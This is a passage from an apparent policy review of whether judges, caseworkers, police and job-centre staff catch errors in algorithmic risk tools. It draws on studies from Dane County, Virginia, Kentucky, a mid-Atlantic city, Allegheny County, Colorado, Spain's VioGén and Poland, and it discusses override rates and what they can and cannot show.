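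A summary of the full results had been available since January 2024, more than a year before the interim analysis appeared in a journal. Griffin and colleagues again found that judges' decisions shifted modestly toward the tool's advice. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% without it, and cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of people in the group with the printout committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference easily explained by chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

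Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the tool did not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail itself has little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter condition. If so, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime. It could still have kept harmless people out of jail, but the number of jail days did not change, so there is no sign that the tool did this.

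The county ended randomization before the answer was known. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, announced that judges would receive the printout for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. In its *2024 Year in Review*, the Dane County Community Justice Council acknowledged that the tool had "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements".

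### Virginia: leniency for the young

A 1994 reform in Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, the state set out to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission built a risk score to identify those least likely to commit another felony within three years. From July 2002, courts across Virginia used the score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

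The score drew on age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. If it fell below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Alternative punishment usually meant probation or a short jail term instead of prison. Judges who wanted the exact score had to look through the worksheets behind the cover sheet.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff, who got a tick, with defendants just above it, who had nearly the same score but no tick. It also compared sentences before and after the tool arrived, using defendants who were not eligible for a score to account for general trends.

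A recommendation for diversion made judges more lenient. Defendants just below the cutoff, who received one, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended. Across all eligible defendants, the incarceration rate and the average sentence stayed the same, because lighter sentences for low scorers were offset by heavier ones for high scorers. This change should have reduced crime if it meant that more of the likely reoffenders were incarcerated, yet Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

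Judges' treatment of young defendants explains much of this. Age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft. Relative to older defendants, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points after the tool was introduced, and their sentences rose by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

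In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have fallen overall but young people would have received longer sentences. The judges' discretion therefore prevented some of the reduction the state wanted and spared young people most of the additional time. Whether this was a failure of the policy or a correction of it depends on whether one thinks young people should serve longer sentences because of their age.

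Stevenson and Doleac tested two other possible reasons why safety did not improve. They found that incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which counts against the first, that prison made high scorers more likely to reoffend later and so cancelled the benefit of locking them up. The second was that the score might predict reoffending poorly. Even under ideal conditions, their own predictive model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both it and the official score could still sort many defendants by risk. It is unclear how much of this the judges already knew from the file.

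Lawyers also had a part in these choices. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and lawyers had the score while they negotiated. Some of the leniency towards young defendants may therefore have come from prosecutors, who expected the judge to approve it.

A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Offenders just above a cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet after the state introduced the tool, incarceration rates and sentences for rape fell on average. One possible reason is that a low score protected judges politically by giving them a second opinion to point to. In interviews, many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

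### Kentucky: advice as cover

Kentucky's 2011 law, House Bill 463, allows a closer look at this idea because it changed the advice to judges much more than the information they had. Before the law, a court employee phoned the judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, described the case, and could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without cash bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

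The checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, and high risk began at 14. With this threshold, 90% of cases received the lenient recommendation, although judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail. A threshold of 4 points would have matched existing practice. Albright stresses that the same predictions are compatible with either threshold, so the recommendation was a policy choice that the state attached to a score.

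Release without cash bail rose from 31% to 46% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. This is a large change for a law that judges could override with two words, but they still required cash bail in roughly half the cases where the law advised against it.

The advice appears to have done more than tell judges who was dangerous. Albright estimates that judges already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, so that information alone should have changed little. She also found that release without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors (no convictions, missed hearings or pending cases). Any judge could see that these people were low risk without the advice.

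Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can pass some of the blame to the legislature, which wrote it. Officials can also be blamed for departing from a recommendation. In an example Albright cites, a person given low bail committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

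The results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Judges may have felt that they ought to respect a statute, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Either motive would also make release more common among people who were obviously low risk. Under all three explanations, the advice changed decisions without making judges better at predicting, which is a reason to test scores and recommendations separately.

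The law was meant to reduce the jail population, but its early effect on releases seems to have faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and that more than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016. The article quotes Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the Virginia study and whom Albright credits with the first study of the reform. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they would not cover most of a gradual decline.

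The effect on actual release was smaller still. According to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, Kentucky released 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants before the reform and 67% after it. Full compliance would have raised the share by 37 percentage points instead of 4. Part of the gap probably arises because many defendants can pay their bail, so dropping the payment changes the form of their release but not whether they are released. The brief also reports that some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others, so a defendant's chance of benefiting from the reform depended heavily on which judge decided the case.

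### Race and sex

A score that leaves out race can still change how judges treat Black and white defendants, because judges decide when to follow it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined this in Kentucky. According to The Intercept, judges overrode the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. The recommendation was the same for both groups, so the difference came from the judges' discretion. Kentucky's reform also widened racial disparities in release, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Unequal overrides may not be the only cause, because the statewide gap would also grow if judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendations more closely than judges elsewhere, even if every judge treated both groups alike.

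In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial disparities, although their estimates were too imprecise to exclude a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, because Black defendants had higher scores on average and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Full compliance with the score would have removed this difference in leniency but increased the effect of Black defendants' higher average scores. In the simulations, racial disparities might have risen slightly, though this result was not robust.

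The Dane County study found no racial effect from giving judges the printout. However, the tool alone would have made significantly more errors about non-white arrestees than judges deciding without it. In Dane County, judges' discretion protected a group that it seems to have harmed in Kentucky, so one cannot assume that a judge's overrides will make a tool fairer or less fair.

In the preliminary Dane County data, the printout may have affected decisions about women and men differently. Counts reported by Imai and colleagues imply that 79% of women received a signature bond without the printout and 84% with it, while the share among men went from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. With about 200 women in each group, the difference for women could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, judges' use of a tool that ignores sex widened an existing gap between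 men and women.

### Errors or different aims?

Judges in all three places responded to the scores but also rejected much of the advice. How much they rejected depended partly on how lenient the designers had made the recommendations. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about seven cases out of ten, whereas Kentucky's law called for nearly three times as much leniency as judges had been showing. A low compliance rate can therefore mean that judges distrust a tool's predictions or that they disagree with the policy its designers chose.

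The Virginia results also make the false-override rate harder to interpret. Suppose a score marks a 20-year-old as likely to reoffend, the judge orders probation, and he does reoffend. If the score is assessed only on whether it predicted reoffending, the judge has overridden a correct output. But the judge may have expected him to reoffend and still thought prison undeserved. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the score, and training in this would help a judge who had misread the risk, but it would not change the mind of one who had read it correctly and was pursuing another goal.

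Bail decisions should in principle be simpler than sentencing, because bail is not meant to punish. Stevenson and Doleac still expect judges' reluctance to jail teenagers and young adults to influence them. They suspect that earlier research counted some deliberate leniency as error and so overestimated how often judges misjudge risk.

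## When judges override an algorithm, are they right?

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its advice, and that 10% did better. In Dane County, by contrast, the tool alone would have done worse than the judge at avoiding unnecessary cash bail.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known earlier evidence that algorithms can predict misconduct better than judges. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City and simulated letting it choose whom to release. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, the model could have cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to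 41.9% with no more crime.

The New York judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and hold low-risk people accused of something serious. When stricter judges detained more people, they added defendants from across the range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. A second model, trained only to copy the judges' decisions, did better at reducing crime than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

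Kleinberg and colleagues did not test what happens when judges see the algorithm's advice. In theory, a judge who sees it could make better decisions than either the algorithm or a judge without it, by following the advice in ordinary cases and departing from it when she has information that the algorithm lacks.

### What the overrides did

Angelova and colleagues looked for this benefit in 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm was a points checklist, which its developers had tested on local defendants and updated several times. It predicted misconduct almost as well as a more complex model designed like the New York one.

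The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, and 17% stayed in jail, but often these were different people. Based on the override rates for each kind of recommendation, in every 100 cases judges detained about ten defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released about nine it recommended detaining. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently override release recommendations to detain people. Some of the overrides in this city may have started with pretrial officers, who had already advised the judge to depart from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention.

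The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, so about two more people per 100 defendants missed court or were rearrested. Because the algorithm would have jailed the same number of people, judges also jailed about two more people who would have done neither, in place of the two who did. The algorithm would have reduced both errors equally, so the result holds whichever error a court considers worse.

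Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, and a lottery would produce the same rate among those it released. Among the people who actually went free, the rate was 15.9%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that of the 17 defendants jailed out of every 100, only one or two would have committed misconduct, fewer than in a random group of that size. However, the margin of error is wide, and the true number could be anything from none to three or four.

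The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of about 6 points, so the share who beat it could be anywhere from almost none to about 22%. The evidence that the average judge did worse than the algorithm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that some judges did better. The 90% estimate also depends on a correction for chance, which pulls each judge's noisy result towards the average and assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve. A more flexible method gave 92%.

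The figures of 2.4 points and nearly 70% come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues published a version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same headline shares of 90% and 10%. They again found that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

### What set the better judges apart

A judge near the bottom of the ranking had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher than one near the top. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise), so luck does not explain the whole gap.

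Judges elsewhere also differ widely. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, matched similar bail cases in Harris County, Texas. A single magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The study did not measure what defendants did after release, so it cannot show which magistrates were right.

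To find out what good judges do differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. The weaker group contains those who were at least 90% likely to do worse than the algorithm. The stronger group contains the rest, including some who probably also do worse than the algorithm. On average, the weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the stronger ones lowered it by 1.5.

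The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. They seem to differ in how they used facts that the algorithm ignores, which Angelova and colleagues call private information. Much of this information was in the written report that every judge received. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is strongly related to risk. They were more lenient than the stronger judges towards people accused of violence against an adult, and towards people whom a pretrial officer had flagged as a threat or as having another aggravating factor, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

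Angelova and colleagues also modelled how each group of judges usually decided, using only the information available to the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they usually had a good reason when they departed from their normal pattern. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions.

The two groups also reacted differently after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Even so, the weaker judges' release rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the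 US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows the drop reaching about 12 points at its largest. Across all judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people with low risk scores, and misconduct among those released hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues attribute this to how easily a recent, vivid event comes to mind. Fear of blame would produce the same pattern. In either case, the extra caution did not make the decisions more accurate.

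In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much various factors mattered when they decided whether to require money for release. Stronger judges said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. Their decisions were consistent with these answers. They required money less often and ordered supervision or conditions on drugs and alcohol more often.

Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence on what makes a good judge is only suggestive. The survey covers fewer than half the judges and relies on self-reports. The difference between the two groups' reactions to shocking cases falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. And if supervision or drug treatment reduces misconduct, some of the stronger judges may owe their results to better release conditions rather than better choices about whom to release.

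The finding about police experience is weaker still. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics, which also included experience, sex, party and past work as a prosecutor. Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance alone about a third of the time.

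### Is misconduct the right yardstick?

This assessment of the judges assumes that they aimed only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires that, but judges may still pursue other aims. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates sometimes released people who already faced a felony charge, reasoning that the pending case would ensure punishment for any new offence. Researchers who test only prediction can wrongly count such a choice as an error, as they can with leniency towards young people in Virginia.

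Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' priorities could explain their poor results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in case judges were deliberately lenient towards one group. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Leniency towards young defendants, for example, is therefore unlikely to explain the result. These checks would not detect leniency towards people with small children at home, because the groups do not separate parents from others.

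Another weakness is that the study uses new arrests to measure crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol. The judges did similarly badly when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, so uneven policing probably doesn't fully explain the judges' poor results. But that check rests on less data, because most of the recorded misconduct consisted of new arrests alone.

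Other critics object to using prediction as the standard. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, O'Neil, a critic of such tools, calls the question of when to jail people philosophical and political, and says an algorithm is hard to write when people have not agreed on an answer. If a city's law leaves out the harm that detention does to a defendant's family, a judge who considers it may be making a better decision and still score worse. The study can show that judges fell short of what the law asked of them, but not that the law was right to ask it.

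The economist Ashesh Rambachan addressed part of this objection by reanalysing the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. This is compatible with the 90% in the other city, which counts every judge who did worse than the algorithm for any reason. The 20% figure is safer to cite against the view that judges have good reasons of their own.

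The study also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. Its most cautious estimate extended the line through the judges' results only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the outcome least favourable to the algorithm for everyone that judge detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result therefore depends little on the shape of the line, but it holds only if judges on the same shift received comparable defendants.

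### Why Dane County came out the other way

The Dane County trial seems to contradict all this. But it compared a different tool with different judges, and it asked a different question.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's harsher recommendation | Detention, 16% of cases | Cash bail, 36% of cases |
| Harsher outcome in practice | Detention, 17% of cases | Cash bail, 25% of cases |
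| How researchers compared tool and judge | At the same release rate | With the tool's recommendations as issued |
| Main outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |
| Results for individual judges | Yes | No, only an average |

The threshold for requiring cash bail probably matters most. Suppose 25 of every 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. A judge who required cash from exactly those 25 would make no errors, while a tool that ranked everyone perfectly but required cash from 36 would do so unnecessarily 11 times. Counts in an earlier version of the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues show a gap of this size between the tool and the judge. The tool could therefore have ranked defendants as well as the judge did and still have required cash unnecessarily more often.

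This is also why the weight given to each error matters only in Dane County. A harsher tool recommends more unnecessary cash bail but may miss fewer crimes, so someone has to weigh one error against the other. When release rates are equal, the two errors rise and fall together, so this choice doesn't arise.

The tools and the information available to judges differed too. Dane County's tool was poor at predicting missed court dates, and the judge there sometimes learned about a person's job and family from the defence. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges had usually decided before the hearing, where public defenders added little. A judge who learns more about the defendant is more likely to make useful corrections. The officials in Dane County may also have resembled the better 10%.

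The choice of outcome is a less likely explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone also made significantly more errors than the judge when the outcome was missed court dates or violent crime instead of any new crime.

A comparison like the one in Dane County helps a court that wants to know what would happen if it always followed a tool's recommendations, because those recommendations have a threshold built in. The mid-Atlantic study measures how well the tool ranks people, which a court needs to know if it can set its own threshold.

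### One override rule for every judge

If the mid-Atlantic city had banned overrides and kept the same release rate, misconduct would probably have fallen. Most defendants and their neighbours would have gained. But a low-risk person whom the algorithm wrongly marked as dangerous would have lost the chance of getting a judge who could see the mistake. Letting every judge override protects that person only if one of the better judges hears the case, and it exposes other defendants to the other judges' errors.

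A court that wanted to compromise by letting only its better judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too noisy to show reliably how each one performs, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. Good and bad judges overrode about equally often, so a supervisor could not single out the bad ones by questioning those with the most overrides. The court would also have to explain to defendants and judges why a statistical ranking gives some judges less power than others.

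Public pressure does not seem to improve the use of overrides either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little throughout, although an authority that measured only compliance would have recorded an improvement.

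A rule could instead depend on the type of case. In Rambachan's analysis of New York, an algorithm improved on the judges when it replaced them only in cases where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced them in all cases, whether it improved on them depended on how one weighed crime against detention. Such a rule would not require ranking judges, but a court would first need evidence of the cases in which its own judges make systematic mistakes.

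Angelova and colleagues propose giving the algorithm the facts that good judges use, or teaching weaker judges to disregard race and to check what a defendant can afford before setting bail. They also suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who later committed misconduct. These measures could narrow the differences in how well judges override the algorithm while leaving them all the power to do so. However, the study's evidence for them is only suggestive, and a court would have to try them to find out whether weaker judges can learn to override well.

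## Do caseworkers, police and other officials catch the tool's mistakes?

Researchers seldom know which of a tool's predictions about people were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let them find out. After August 2016, the county's child protection hotline displayed some risk scores calculated from faulty data, and researchers could later work out the correct scores.

### A software fault at a child protection hotline

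The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and the county cannot investigate them all. An investigation burdens a family, but a missed case can end in a child's death. Call screeners decide which reports a social worker should follow up with a visit.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives screeners a score from 1 to 20 based on the county's records on a family. One model estimates how likely the county is to place a child outside the home, and a second estimates how likely someone is to report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that any child in the report gets from either model. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite this label, the screener can still close the report without an investigation if a supervisor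 approves.

The fault made database queries return zeros even when a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had been shown. Most were the same or close. The analysis covers 11,802 reports for which the screener had seen a score and was free to decide. It excludes allegations that the county was legally required to investigate.

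The screeners did use the tool. They chose about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after the tool was introduced, but the mix of reports they chose changed. Among families whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also departed from the score when it was wrong, at least when it was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, the two shares would have been equal. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score caused the rise from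 58% to 71%, since the rise seems to include families for whom the screen showed a low score.

Scores that were too high misled the screeners more. Below the top range of scores, they investigated overrated families about as often as correctly rated families with the same displayed score. In the top range they did somewhat better, investigating 57% of families who had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all families who had it. The gap is modest, and screeners may also have had good reason not to investigate some correctly labelled families, for instance if a social worker had visited the month before.

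De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar accident in Maryland, where people miscalculated the sentences recommended to judges. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Officials may therefore resist errors in one direction but accept them in the other.

The Allegheny screeners probably did not know that anything was wrong with the software. But they had heard the caller, and they could open the county's data system, where the family's history appeared correctly. They could therefore correct a wrong score without recognising it as wrong, because they had formed their opinion from better evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but that they might also have trusted this summary and stopped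 looking at the original records.

The social workers who visited the families mostly confirmed these choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those the tool had scored too low and for 15% of the others. Social workers did not visit the families the screeners turned away, so those decisions can't be checked in the same way.

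The fault was also relatively easy to catch. Replacing a family's history with zeros changes scores most for families with long histories, and anyone who opens the file is likely to notice a long history. The results are weaker evidence about whether officials catch errors that leave no trace in the records.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny study cannot show whether the tool made children safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this with a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, again with a score from 1 to 20. It bases the score on the family's past contact with child protection and other social services, not on the new allegation.

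The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly assigned each household to a group whose score the team could look up or a group for which the screen stayed blank, even if someone reported the family again. The team looked up the score only after hearing the whole allegation read aloud. Using the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

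Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so this result on its own misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and the share of children with extremely high values on it fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

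The result calls for caution because Grimon and Mills registered the six components before the trial but not the way of combining them, and none of the six is significant at the 5% level by itself. Confirmed diagnoses of maltreatment were also too rare to draw conclusions from. Still, all six components fell, and when a temporary outage hid the score in about one in ten of the cases where the team should have seen it, those children fared no better than the group without scores.

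The teams did not achieve this by following the tool. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the tool, and in both cases high-scoring families were hardly more likely to be investigated than low-scoring ones. An authority that measured how often staff followed the score would have concluded that they ignored it.

But with the scores, the teams chose different families to investigate. Among children they did not investigate, later harm was lower in the group with scores, which suggests that the teams had missed fewer children in danger. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in that group, compared with 6% in the group without scores.

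Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Notes from the meetings fit this account: teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the benefits came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But word counts are weak evidence of how people think, and a reminder to consider family history might have worked as well as the score.

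The effects on disparities are less certain. In the group without scores, later harm was higher among girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families, and probably among Black children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller in the group with scores, but chance could explain the reduction. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after finding an error in how their statistical software handled the test.

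They also found that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than another low-scoring child. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in one of the groups compared, so a county with a larger Black population would need to repeat the test before relying on the result.

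The county could not legally let the tool decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They concluded that teams with the tool probably did better on both harm and fairness than the tool would have done alone. The trial does not show how often teams corrected the tool's errors, because the tool gave scores but did not recommend decisions. A team that decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 was therefore not overriding the tool, and may have had good reason to think that another investigation would achieve no more than the last.

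### Police officers and domestic violence in Spain

Few authorities have run a trial or published an account of a software fault, so for most tools in routine use the only evidence on oversight is how often staff depart from the tool's output. The best-known figure comes from Spain, where police officers reportedly keep the risk level the software assigns in 95% of cases.

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced the VioGén software in 2007 to protect women from violent partners and former partners. An officer who takes a woman's complaint fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man, the woman and their circumstances. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the Spanish organisation Eticas carried out without access to the ministry's data, describes a version with 35 risk indicators. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, and each level has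 set police measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels, and she receives an alarm button at the highest.

Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The current police protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025*, in effect since 30 June 2025, keeps this rule. Officers can raise the level based on signs that the questionnaire does not cover, if the woman's protection requires it.

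Both Eticas and AlgorithmWatch trace the 95% figure to a 2014 study, and the ministry has since revised the questionnaire more than once and replaced the whole system. Officials still gave the New York Times a figure of about 95% for a report that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have measured it again or repeated the old number.

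Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their judgment to the software. It also cites research from the Covid-19 pandemic, when officers had more work and relied more on the automatic result. This suggests that some of the agreement may come from lack of time. But as with the Durham police and HART, frequent agreement does not prove that officers are deferring to the software.

The outcomes do not establish whether police catch VioGén's mistakes. The Star reports that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. Judges reviewed 98 of these killings and found that the software had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk.

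Most of the victims were at those two levels because most of the women were. About 87% of active cases in 2021 were there, according to figures in Eticas' audit. Comparing the victims with these cases is rough, because the killings happened over many years, but it suggests that women at the higher levels were in much greater danger and that the software does sort cases by risk. To know whether officers failed to correct the software in those 55 cases, someone would have to check what the officers knew at the time.

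The override rate may also miss much of officers' influence. Officers decide whether to mark each indicator as present, absent or unknown, and the protocol lets them complete the form again for up to 72 hours as new information arrives. An officer who finds the risk level too low could reconsider a doubtful answer about jealousy or threats and change it, which would raise the level without being recorded as an override.

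Article 14 may not apply to VioGén. Martínez Garay (2025) argues in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that the tool does not currently count as AI under the Act because it does not keep learning once in use. She makes the same argument about RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or behave dangerously. This reading is disputable because the Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment, not one that must. Machine learning may be added to both tools, which would make the argument harder to sustain.

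### Job centres in Poland

Polish job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three categories. A person's category determined which programmes were open to them, such as training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. An article published by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

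According to HIIG, the rules also made it difficult to change a category, in addition to the workloads and wary managers that the EDPS describes. A low override rate under these conditions would be weak evidence that the categories were right.

The procedure also kept the unemployed from checking the recorded answers, though they were the people most likely to notice a mistake. Advisers asked open questions and then picked the closest answer from a fixed list, which had 22 options for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry advised staff to conceal the questionnaire and the list of answers from the unemployed so that they could not manipulate the result. A woman caring for her sick father could therefore be recorded as unwilling to work without knowing it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports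 that the unemployed also could not contest their category or demand that a person review it.

The ministry's worry had some basis. After a dispute that went partly through the courts, the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published the questions and the scoring rules. This helped people understand their category and, in some cases, game it. But secrecy meant that an adviser would rarely hear of an error from the person being categorised.

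### What a very low override rate can mean

A very low override rate limits how many of the tool's errors officials can correct. If they change 5% of outputs and 20% are wrong, they correct at most a quarter of the errors. If only 4% are wrong, they could in principle correct them all. Calculating this limit requires the tool's error rate, which the authority often does not know.

The tool may be good, officials may defer to it, or they may disagree with it and find an override too much trouble. These explanations predict different results if an authority collects more data:

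| Reason for the low rate | A second expert reviews accepted cases without seeing the output | Officials note their own view before they see the output | The authority makes overrides easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is usually right | Finds few errors | Their view mostly matches the output | Little changes |
| Officials defer to the tool | Finds many errors | Their view often differs, and they then abandon it | Little changes |
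| Overrides are costly | Finds many errors | Their view often differs, and they keep it to themselves | Overrides rise, mostly where the output was wrong |

The second expert is more useful for checking a fact, such as why someone is out of work, than for checking a prediction. Comparing busy days with quiet ones also helps. If officers override the tool less when they have more cases, and the cases are similar, the tool's quality cannot be the reason.

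Allegheny County's rules would let researchers directly test whether screeners override the tool less often when overriding takes more effort. A screener needs a supervisor's approval to turn away a family with a placement score of 18, but not one with a score of 17. Families with these two scores should be nearly alike, so a sudden jump in investigations at 18 would show the combined effect of the label attached to that score and the approval requirement. Separating the two effects would take another comparison, such as keeping the label but dropping the requirement.

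### Overrides in only one direction

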